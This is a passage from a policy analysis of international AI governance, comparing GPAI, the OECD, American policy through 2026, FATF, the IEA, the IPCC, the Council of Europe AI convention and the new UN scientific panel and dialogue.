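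This explains why governments used the OECD for GPAI and for the Hiroshima reports. There is much less evidence that the OECD actively protected its own role. Parker, a government official, made the argument about duplication, and the OECD agreed to serve as GPAI's secretariat. In a 2020 press report circulated by the Rijksoverheid, the Dutch central government, OECD counsellor Sarah Box attributed the slow start to governments, which "needed to reach a certain comfort level with the concept".

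An organisation can expand its role by offering help as well as by blocking rivals, and the OECD did end up with the whole partnership. But this doesn't explain Bletchley, because the British government created its own institute and summit when it could have asked the OECD to do the work.

### The countries where the developers are

Common rules for advanced AI would mostly restrict a few companies, and most of the leading ones are American. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He also said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use America's leading AI platforms live outside the United States. These figures come from a government speech promoting exports, but they show how American officials see the stakes.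 The American government already influences these companies through domestic law and would have to share that influence in an international agency.

Roger, like Keohane and Victor, expects a country in this position to get its way, because it does well even if talks fail. If other governments want a strong organisation and the United States is content with none, they have to accept something closer to what the United States wants if it is to join. Roger thinks this happened with the GATT, when European states that may have preferred a more formal body had to accept the American choice. The same pattern fits GPAI, which lost its policy role and its independent secretariat before the United States joined.

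Powerful countries do sometimes accept formal organisations, especially when they get extra votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, describes two contrasting cases. The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to an international organisation, Intelsat, for good publicity. Under Intelsat's first rules, major decisions required the American votes plus a small share from other members. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, had no such weighted voting, and the United States did not join.

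Under GPAI's old rules, the United States had one of 29 votes. That probably mattered little to it because GPAI had so little to decide. The United States would be much more reluctant to accept an agency with power over American developers without weighted votes or a veto.

China also has leading AI developers, yet it proposed a treaty-based organisation, so having strong companies does not by itself make a government avoid treaties. But a treaty that creates an organisation for cooperation need not restrict any company, so the proposal does not show that China would accept binding limits on its own developers.

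### American policy from 2019 to 2026

The United States was the main constraint on how formal the Western efforts could become. Its reasons have been fairly consistent, though its attitude to individual bodies has changed.

In January 2020 the United States was the only G7 government that did not support the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). France's digital affairs minister, Cédric O, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". Lynne Parker, of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, feared that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and hold back the technology.

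Four months later the United States joined, partly to isolate China. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from an opinion article published the day before ministers launched GPAI, accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to punish critics of its pandemic response and presented GPAI as a project for democratic countries.

The Biden administration, in office from January 2021 to January 2025, was much more willing to work with other governments on AI safety. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, created a testing institute and hosted the first meeting of the institute network. It also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024, so it did not oppose every binding text.

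The Biden administration was more cooperative than Trump's, but it did not propose an international agency. Its strongest measures kept power over companies in Washington. A 2023 executive order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the American government, and a later export rule sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. This is probably the best evidence that American reluctance to share control goes beyond one president.

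President Trump reversed much of this domestic policy after returning to office in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States refused to endorse the summit's main statement. In October Kratsios, by then director of the White House's science office, asked allies for sector-specific rules "tailored to each nation's priorities", according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2025).

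In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that governance "must be local". He complained that forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI encouraged fear, and warned that safety could become an excuse for centralised control.

In 2020, Kratsios had also announced that the United States would join GPAI. He had praised GPAI for having no power to set standards or policy, so the two positions are less contradictory than they look.

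The rest of 2026 followed the same line:

- On 25 June the United States unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that officials presented partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework.
- On 1 September Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December.
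- On 2 September G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies that favoured innovation and training for workers. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented it as the beginning of an American answer to the Shanghai organisation.
- Later that month Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

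*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) noted that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

American policy has been less consistent than these statements suggest. Trump's list of 66 bodies names neither the OECD nor GPAI. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance, and it has stayed in the institute network. It seems to tolerate bodies that compare policies or methods and have no authority over American companies.

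The list also includes exceptions to that pattern, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN University, which do research and cannot regulate anyone. The subject of a body's work may therefore matter as much as its powers. The White House gave no reason for leaving the OECD off the list, and Trump said that his review of other organisations "remains ongoing". The United States pays a large share of the OECD's core budget, so its withdrawal would damage both GPAI and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

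Other governments share responsibility for the outcome. In early 2020 officials from the six willing G7 members were meeting every two weeks and could have founded a stronger body without the United States. But an AI body without the country that has most of the leading developers could have had little effect. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which also placed no limits on developing countries' emissions, and Keohane and Victor call its practical effect narrow and "ultimately symbolic". This was a reason to doubt that a body without the United States would be useful, but no American veto prevented the six from founding one.

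### What other Western governments proposed

Several Western leaders have asked for something more ambitious than a summit or a code. Canada and France went furthest in practice, with their plan for a panel. Other proposals appeared in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

That May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that developing superintelligence would probably require a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted the United Kingdom to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a global panel on AI like the one on climate change.

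None of these ideas produced an agency. Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit and founded a national institute. When asked in 2025, the next government did not commit to an agency. The International AI Safety Report is a close equivalent of von der Leyen's panel, but it has no founding agreement among governments. A nuclear-style inspectorate would have needed access to company computers and model files in other countries, which no government was offering.

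The European Union had less need for an international agency because it was making binding rules itself. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in its market, so the EU can influence American developers without American consent. An international agreement weaker than the Act could have been awkward for it. The EU still joined GPAI, the Hiroshima process and the institute network, where it could promote its approach while giving up little.

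Japan wanted to keep very different regulatory systems compatible. The Hiroshima code gave the EU, the United States and Asian governments a common text without requiring any of them to change their laws. Japan then used the Friends Group to widen support. This approach works well with soft law but would have been difficult with a treaty, because Japan would have had to settle the disagreement between European and American regulators.

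Canada changed its emphasis more than Japan did. It was planning an independent secretariat in 2019 but focused on business use of AI during its 2025 G7 presidency.

The idea of a stronger body came up again at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that French president Emmanuel Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "international forum" to draw up safeguards. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reported that Altman also wanted the forum to agree testing standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead lobbied for a US-led coalition. Amodei's version would cover access to frontier models and a trade framework for chips that excluded China.

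These proposals complicate the argument that developers' home countries have nothing to gain from international rules. The heads of three leading companies thought some coordination would help, although they had a commercial interest in shaping it. Their proposals still fell short of a global inspectorate. By the end of October, the G7 had only listed a group of specialists as an option.

### Is a network quicker and harder to capture?

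One defence of the existing arrangements is that a network of bodies is better than a single organisation. Kal Raustiala and David Victor developed the concept of a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with no hierarchy among them, and Victor and Robert Keohane later applied it to climate change. Keohane and Victor expect one comprehensive institution only where nearly all the most powerful states have similar interests across a broad subject. Otherwise, they expect different problems to attract different groups of countries, each with its own rules.

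Comparing tests of frontier AI models requires a few technically strong institutes, while advice on national AI policy is useful to almost any ministry. It isn't obvious that the same members or staff should do both.

Keohane and Victor also point to the faults of monopolies. Under the UN climate convention, countries could earn credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts, but the convention's politics made the system very hard to fix. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to join the group of countries with binding targets so that it could trade emissions, but procedural rules kept it out. For years the convention had no agreed voting rules, because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

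The claim that informal arrangements are fast is only partly true for AI. Informal groups have produced texts quickly, such as the Hiroshima code and the interim AI safety report, but have taken longer to build lasting arrangements. GPAI launched about eighteen months after Canada presented its mandate in December 2018, even though there was no treaty to ratify, and the institute network was slow to agree on its first joint guidance.

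Formal organisations are not always slower to set up. The OECD's convention took effect nine and a half months after governments signed it, and the signing in Shanghai came less than a year after China's proposal. Signing is only the start of an organisation's work, but the timetable seems to depend at least as much on political agreement as on legal form.

The claim about capture, meaning that one government or industry controls a body's decisions, also needs qualifying. No single government can take over GPAI, the G7, the summits and the institute network at once. When American interest in one of them falls, the others can continue, and the safety report is an example of this.

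But a network also favours powerful countries, because they can move a subject to the forum that suits them best or ignore the forums that don't. Keohane and Victor call this forum-shifting. The United States did it in 2026 when it criticised the UN's dialogue, used its G20 presidency to discourage new bodies, and launched its own declaration through Pax Silica. A small country with two officials working on AI can't easily follow all these forums, let alone influence them. Each body is also small enough that one supporter can matter a great deal, as the British institute does for the safety report.

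Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging a regime complex. The table applies them to the Western-led AI efforts.

| Criterion | Question | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the parts support each other? | Fairly good. The OECD links GPAI with the Hiroshima reports, and the institutes do different work. |
| Accountability | Can anyone hold members to a standard and penalise failure? | Weak. The main penalty is removal from a public list. |
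| Effectiveness | Do members comply, and are the rules the right ones? | Hard to judge. Companies have published safety frameworks, but nobody verifies the Hiroshima reports. |
| Determinacy | Are the rules clear? | Weak. Many commitments depend on what is feasible or appropriate. |
| Sustainability | Could the arrangement survive a political shock? | Mixed. The OECD's programmes have a secure base, but the safety report and institute network rely heavily on Britain. |
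| Epistemic quality | Do the rules follow the science, and can they change with it? | Good on evidence. The safety report and the OECD's revisions keep the information current, but new findings oblige nobody to act. |

The network is much better at producing knowledge than at getting governments or companies to accept obligations. It still improves on the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008, which Keohane and Victor rated poorly on all six criteria.

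Their defence of regime complexes is also more modest than some later uses of it, because they think a good comprehensive institution would be better if governments could agree on one. In his lecture slides *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) advised his audience to "make the best of a bad situation". For AI, American opposition is a strong reason to doubt that governments could have agreed on a global regulator. It is a weaker excuse for the shortage of staff and secure funding, because the United States accepted GPAI's move into the OECD, which provided both without giving anyone power over American companies.

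## Can a body do operational work without a treaty?

A body can inspect countries and put heavy pressure on them without a treaty of its own. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, does this from the OECD's headquarters in Paris. A treaty matters more when governments want each other to bear a lasting cost, as the members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) did when they agreed to store oil.

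Two other cases help distinguish legal form from practical effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked since 1988 without a founding treaty. The Council of Europe's binding AI treaty creates no new organisation and had not entered into force by late October 2026.

### A task force with no founding treaty

G7 leaders set up FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, at first to study and develop measures against money laundering, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. It was formally temporary for its first thirty years. In the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), ministers made it open-ended from 2020 but specified that the mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* (2015), a legal commentary on the previous mandate, likewise concluded that FATF has no binding founding document.

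The OECD provides FATF's secretariat, as it did for GPAI before 2024, but FATF's members have much more control over the staff and the money than GPAI's members had. The Plenary, a meeting of all the members, appoints the executive secretary and approves the budget. It also sets each member's dues, which consist of an equal base fee plus an amount based on the OECD's scale. A member that repeatedly fails to pay on time can lose its membership, so the dues are compulsory in practice, although no treaty makes them a legal debt.

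FATF's 2019 mandate lists 38 members, including China, India, the United States and Russia, though FATF suspended Russia in 2023. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's standards, according to its *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, and nine regional bodies help to review these jurisdictions.

### One review, step by step

FATF's October 2024 procedures set out how members review each other. FATF amended them again in December 2025, according to PwC Plus' *2022 Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG*, so some details may have changed.

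1. The country and the secretariat agree a timetable at least 18 months before the final discussion. About seven months before the visit, FATF confirms a team of five or six assessors. Most are officials from other member countries, and between them they have legal, financial and law-enforcement experience.
2. The country sends in its laws and an account of its main risks. The assessors mark each detailed requirement as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. Other governments can report on how well the country has cooperated with them.
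3. The assessors visit for about 13 to 16 working days to judge whether the system works in practice, using eleven intended outcomes. They can meet banks and other private bodies without a government official in the room.
4. At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the Plenary. The country comments on two drafts, and reviewers from other countries check that the report is consistent with earlier ones.
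5. The Plenary usually discusses the report for three to four hours. It can order changes only by consensus, so the country under review can't remove a finding that another member insists on keeping.
6. The country normally has three years to carry out the most important recommendations. Countries with good results report on their own progress, while outside experts check those with weaker results.
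7. FATF refers the countries with the worst results to a special review group. Low effectiveness on six of the eleven outcomes is enough for referral. A country that the group takes up usually has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it publicly.

The pressure then increases in stages. A country that still has serious problems negotiates an action plan with deadlines and goes on the grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". If it makes too little progress or withholds political support, FATF can ask members to have their banks examine business with that country more closely. In the last stage, FATF can call for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings.

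Monaco went through the final stages under the previous round's rules. It had been on the grey list since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). In June 2026 FATF provisionally approved Monaco's reforms but still had to inspect them on site (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Under the current procedures, an on-site visit normally lasts two days and involves at least five reviewers.

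On 30 October FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from its grey list. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters).

### Where the pressure comes from

FATF cannot fine a country or close a bank, so it relies on national regulators, who have legal powers. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their obligations, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF was then calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for closer checks on business with Myanmar.

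Banks that ignore these warnings risk trouble with their own regulators, so a bank may ask customers from a listed country for more documents, charge them more or drop them. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was put on the grey list. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that put off investors. Still, governments change their laws to get off the list, which suggests that they expect being on it to hurt them.

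The members also supply much of the labour. Each must provide a minimum number of assessors and reviewers, and any member that has not done so by June 2031 will have to pay for the shortfall. GPAI relied on outside experts too, but they were volunteers who gave a few hours a month.

This system weakens FATF's legitimacy. Most of the 200 or so governments that have accepted the standards have no seat of their own in the Plenary, and no parliament had to ratify an agreement giving FATF this influence. In October 2024 FATF (2024) changed its criteria to relieve pressure on the least developed countries, which it will now put under active review only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk. It expected that the change could halve the number of countries with limited capacity on the lists. The correction was sensible, but it suggests that the earlier criteria had burdened many countries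 that mattered little to global finance.

FATF's history is a reason for patience with the AI bodies. It published its first blacklist in 2000, eleven years after its creation, and GPAI is only six years old. But FATF had a standard for judging countries almost from the start, because it issued its first forty recommendations in 1990.

### What the oil agency's treaty adds

The IEA was a response to the oil crisis of 1973–74, when Arab producers cut supplies and prices roughly quadrupled. In November 1974 the OECD Council adopted a decision creating the agency as an autonomous body within the OECD. A few days later the founding members signed a treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which they applied provisionally until it entered into force in January 1976.

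The OECD could have housed an energy office under the Council's decision alone, since it already had premises, staff rules and legal personality. The treaty's purpose was to bind governments to prepare for the next crisis.

Its best-known duty is to hold emergency oil stocks. A member that is a net oil importer must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country with net imports of one million barrels a day therefore needs 90 million barrels, which would cost USD 6.3 billion at USD 70 a barrel, excluding storage.

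Oil stocks suit a treaty because each government has a reason to let others pay for them. Oil trades on a world market, so when one country releases its reserves, prices fall for everyone. A finance minister looking for savings could sell the national stock and hope the neighbours kept theirs. A treaty can't remove that temptation, but it gives every member a legal claim on the others, and the duty to hold stocks survives a change of government.

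The agreement also contains a plan for sharing oil if members lose 7% or more of their normal supply. Once the secretariat finds such a loss, the plan takes effect unless governments vote to stop it. It would be hard to give a secretariat that much influence through a non-binding declaration. Votes in the agency depend partly on oil consumption, which gives the United States a large share. This fits the pattern of powerful countries accepting formal bodies in return for extra votes.

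In practice the members have mostly preferred looser cooperation, such as the two joint releases of oil they agreed in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The treaty has also failed to guarantee compliance. Australia fell below the 90-day level in 2012 and stayed there for years, and the other members could not fine it.

The AI initiatives have not yet asked governments for anything comparable. Countries don't need a treaty to fill in a questionnaire or compare test methods. They would have much more reason to want one if they agreed to stop their companies from training certain systems, because each would give up an advantage that a rival could take.

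### A scientific panel that borrows its office

Canada and France modelled their original plan on the IPCC. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the panel by their own decisions in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the same year. It now has 195 member governments.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a small secretariat at the World Meteorological Organization's headquarters in Geneva. It runs largely on voluntary contributions. Governments that host the leaders of its working groups usually pay for additional support staff, and hundreds of scientists write the reports without pay from the panel. By 2023 it had completed six rounds of assessment.

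Other treaties have given the panel's work some legal weight. The rules of the Paris Agreement, for example, require governments to use the IPCC's methods when they calculate their national emissions. Like FATF, the panel does not bind anyone itself, but people with legal duties have to use what it produces.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest Western-led equivalent, but no treaty or law makes governments use its findings. It also depends mainly on one government, whereas two UN organisations and many donors support the IPCC. That wider support should help the IPCC survive the US withdrawal that President Trump ordered in January 2026.

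### A binding AI treaty without a new organisation

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, the United States and several other non-member countries took part in the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe.

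The full text appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Governments that join must:

- make sure that the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- put into practice principles on dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability;
- give people enough information to challenge decisions that rely on AI and affect their rights, and a way to complain;
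- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider whether to ban some uses;
- have an independent and properly resourced body to oversee compliance;
- report on what they have done within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Much of the dangerous-capability testing that the AI institutes do before a model's release could therefore fall outside the convention.

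The convention gives governments the most freedom in how they cover private companies. They can apply its principles and duties to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply them directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what companies already have to do there. If the United States ratified the convention, it could choose the looser option of "other appropriate measures" for the leading American developers.

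Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism that the treaty had loopholes and no means of enforcement. The treaty's text largely supports this criticism. Members' representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. Members are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and a government can leave by giving between three and four months' notice.

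The convention's drafters used an existing organisation, the Council of Europe, rather than founding a new one. The Council of Europe's secretariat will assist the Conference, and its secretary general will call meetings when necessary. A country that joins the convention without belonging to the Council of Europe must help pay for the Conference, but it negotiates the amount.

None of this machinery was operating by late 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU had ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature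 of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If the remaining four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

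A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU. Support is still broad, and the signatories from outside Europe include Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the United States. But more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, no individual country had taken on its duties.

Once the convention is in force, lawyers and opposition politicians will be able to cite an international obligation when a government uses AI unfairly, which they cannot do with soft law. Judges in some countries may also be able to apply it. But the convention was never meant as a way to inspect developers or test models.

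### The four cases on the checklist

| Test | FATF | IEA | IPCC | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty in force | No | Yes, alongside an OECD decision | No | Not yet in force |
| Legal personality | None evident; it works through the OECD | Through the OECD | None evident; it works through its UN parents | No; the Council of Europe has it |
| Its own staff | No. The OECD provides them, and members choose the head. | Part of the OECD, under the agency's own director | No. The host organisation provides them. | No. The Council of Europe provides them. |
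| Compulsory dues | In practice | Yes | No | Only for parties outside the Council of Europe, once in force |
| A seat under a host-country agreement | Through the OECD | Through the OECD | Through its host in Geneva | Through the Council of Europe |
| A continuing task between meetings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

FATF has almost the same legal form as GPAI but far more influence. The convention has the stronger legal basis but so far has done no operational work. A low score on the checklist is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a body. The checklist is more useful for finding out who provides a body's staff and money, and how easily they could stop.

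### What the AI initiatives lack

The three working bodies each have a narrow task. FATF deals with illicit finance, the IEA began with oil emergencies, and the IPCC assesses climate research. But GPAI's work ranges from AI agents to agriculture, and each summit host can set a new agenda. The Hiroshima reporting framework and the institute network look more promising than the summits partly because they are more focused.

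The OECD's core budget now supports GPAI and the Hiroshima reports, so funding is less of a problem than it used to be. The AI safety report and the institute network still lack steady funding.

Only some kinds of work require penalties. The IPCC has no penalties and needs none, because it produces knowledge that governments can use as they like. The same is true of the AI safety report and most of GPAI's projects. The Hiroshima code is different because it is supposed to change how companies behave, but the framework's harshest penalty is removal from a public list.

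The AI initiatives also lack a committed core of powerful states. FATF works because the governments that supervise the largest banks want it to work, and the United States is one of its strongest supporters. In AI, the United States accepts joint research and comparisons of test methods but opposes global governance. The European Union, Japan and Canada could keep a secretariat running without American support, but they could not give it much influence over American companies.

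### Why the financial model may not fit AI developers

FATF reviews governments, which supervise thousands of banks. An AI version would have to review how governments supervise developers, but most countries have no leading developer and many have no law on advanced models. In Iceland, for example, reviewers would have almost nothing to assess. The reviews that mattered would be those of the United States, China and a few others.

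Those are also the hardest countries to pressure. FATF has put some of its own members on the grey list, including Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States. Its harshest measures fall on countries with little influence over the financial system. FATF has not had to show that it could change the behaviour of the state on which the financial system most depends, as an AI body would have to do.

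FATF's penalty would also be difficult to copy. A bank needs other banks to move money across borders, so a warning from FATF quickly affects its business. But an AI company can sell access to its model over the internet, or release the model for anyone to download, without the help of rival developers. No regulator tells its customers to avoid a developer with a poor safety record.

Without a treaty, governments could still refuse to buy from developers that fail a review, keep their products out of the market or restrict their supply of advanced chips. The EU already has some of this power through its AI Act. But the United States has the most influence over the chip supply, and it is unlikely to use that influence against its own companies on the advice of an international body.

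Speed is a further problem. A FATF review takes about 18 months from the agreed timetable to the Plenary, and each round lasts six years. Developers release new models much faster. Instead of individual models, reviewers could examine a government's rules and inspectors, which change more slowly. They would still need an agreed standard, and the testing institutes have only recently produced their first joint guidance.

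Part of the model could still work without a treaty. GPAI's members could send small teams to examine how each government oversees AI in hospitals, policing or public benefits, where nearly every country has something to review. The OECD has long run similar reviews in other fields. Extending the AI reviews to the most capable models would be much harder, because the American government would have to let foreign officials examine how it oversees OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

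## What has the United Nations set up for AI?

The United Nations (UN) has created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together once a year. The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, established both on 26 August 2025. It gave them no staff or budget of their own, so they rely on existing UN staff.

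The plan came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 for twelve months. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They published their conclusions in September 2024 in *Governing AI for Humanity*.

### Who belonged to what

The advisory body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each country had joined. The seven were:

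- the OECD AI Principles;
- the G20 principles drawn from them;
- GPAI's ministerial declaration of 2022;
- a statement by G7 ministers in 2023;
- the Bletchley Declaration;
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

A country had to take part in its own right, not just as a member of the European Union or the African Union. The sample excluded regional initiatives and UN texts, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted in 2021.

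| Initiatives joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| All seven | 7 |
| One to six | 68 |
| None | 118 |

The 118 outsiders included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in its Latin American and Caribbean group. They included only one of the 23 countries in the Eastern European group and none of the 29 in the Western group. Some of the 118 had an AI industry. Nine were among the world's top 60 AI nations, according to slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

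The figure of seven is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems, because one of the sampled texts was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it also depends on the sample, which ended in May 2024. Since then, 89 countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and adding it to the sample would reduce the number of countries that had joined none of the texts to about 104 at most. A country could count as a party just by endorsing a text that others had drafted, so the count of parties probably overstates how many governments had real influence.

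### Seven recommendations and no agency

The advisory body made seven recommendations. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution carried out two of them, both in reduced form.

| Recommendation | What the 2025 resolution provided |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report and quarterly research digests | A panel with an annual report and optional thematic briefs |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year, for up to two days |
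| An exchange for comparing technical standards | Nothing |
| A network of training centres that would share computing power and data | Encouragement to UN agencies to help, within their existing resources |
| A global fund for AI | Nothing |
| A global framework for training data | Nothing |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support from existing UN staff |

At Guterres's request, the advisory body also considered an international AI agency, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being. Its consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments also had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The members wanted to propose something the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

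The advisory body also had doubts about the most popular model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA can inspect nuclear programmes partly because they need particular materials and large facilities, which governments mostly control. AI, by contrast, has very broad uses, and private companies hold much of the most powerful technology. The advisory body expected AI-based weapons to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear ones. It pointed to the Financial Action Task Force as proof that a body can get countries to comply without a treaty.

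But the advisory body did not permanently rule out an agency. It listed developments that might justify one, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. It also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a clear threat. In the meantime, it wanted the scientific panel to keep watch.

### From the Compact to the resolution

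World leaders took up the first two recommendations on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN text. In it, they decided to establish a scientific panel and start a dialogue, but left the details to later negotiations.

The advisory body's recommendations inspired governments as they adopted the Compact, according to the OECD (2025). The body's final report came out in the same month as the Compact, so the body must have influenced governments mostly through its interim report and its meetings with them.

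The UN General Assembly set out the details eleven months later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted this resolution without a vote, so no government, including the United States under President Trump, formally opposed it.

Governments reached that consensus partly by leaving things out. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It does not mention the advisory body's proposal that governments use the dialogue to report serious AI incidents to each other, and it contains no rules of procedure for the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on a fuller one.

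### How the panel works

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres held an open call and proposed a list for the General Assembly to approve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and keep their disclosures up to date.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 nominees to the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the panel. It might have blocked a decision in GPAI, where members now act by consensus.

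The members elected two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, as the resolution requires. They are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a policy's likely effects but cannot tell governments to adopt it. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Dialogue.

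Oweke describes a dispute over how much influence governments should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Western governments strongly opposed any such channel. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account fits the resolution, which gives governments no power to approve the panel's findings. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries.

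That independence makes the panel faster. It must report every year, while the climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports and the biodiversity panel takes about three. The drawback, as with the International AI Safety Report, is that no government has to accept the panel's conclusions.

Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Even so, Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The resolution also invites companies to help fund the panel and the Dialogue if the contributions are made public. Publishing the contributions would not remove the panel's reason to please its donors.

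### What the panel has published

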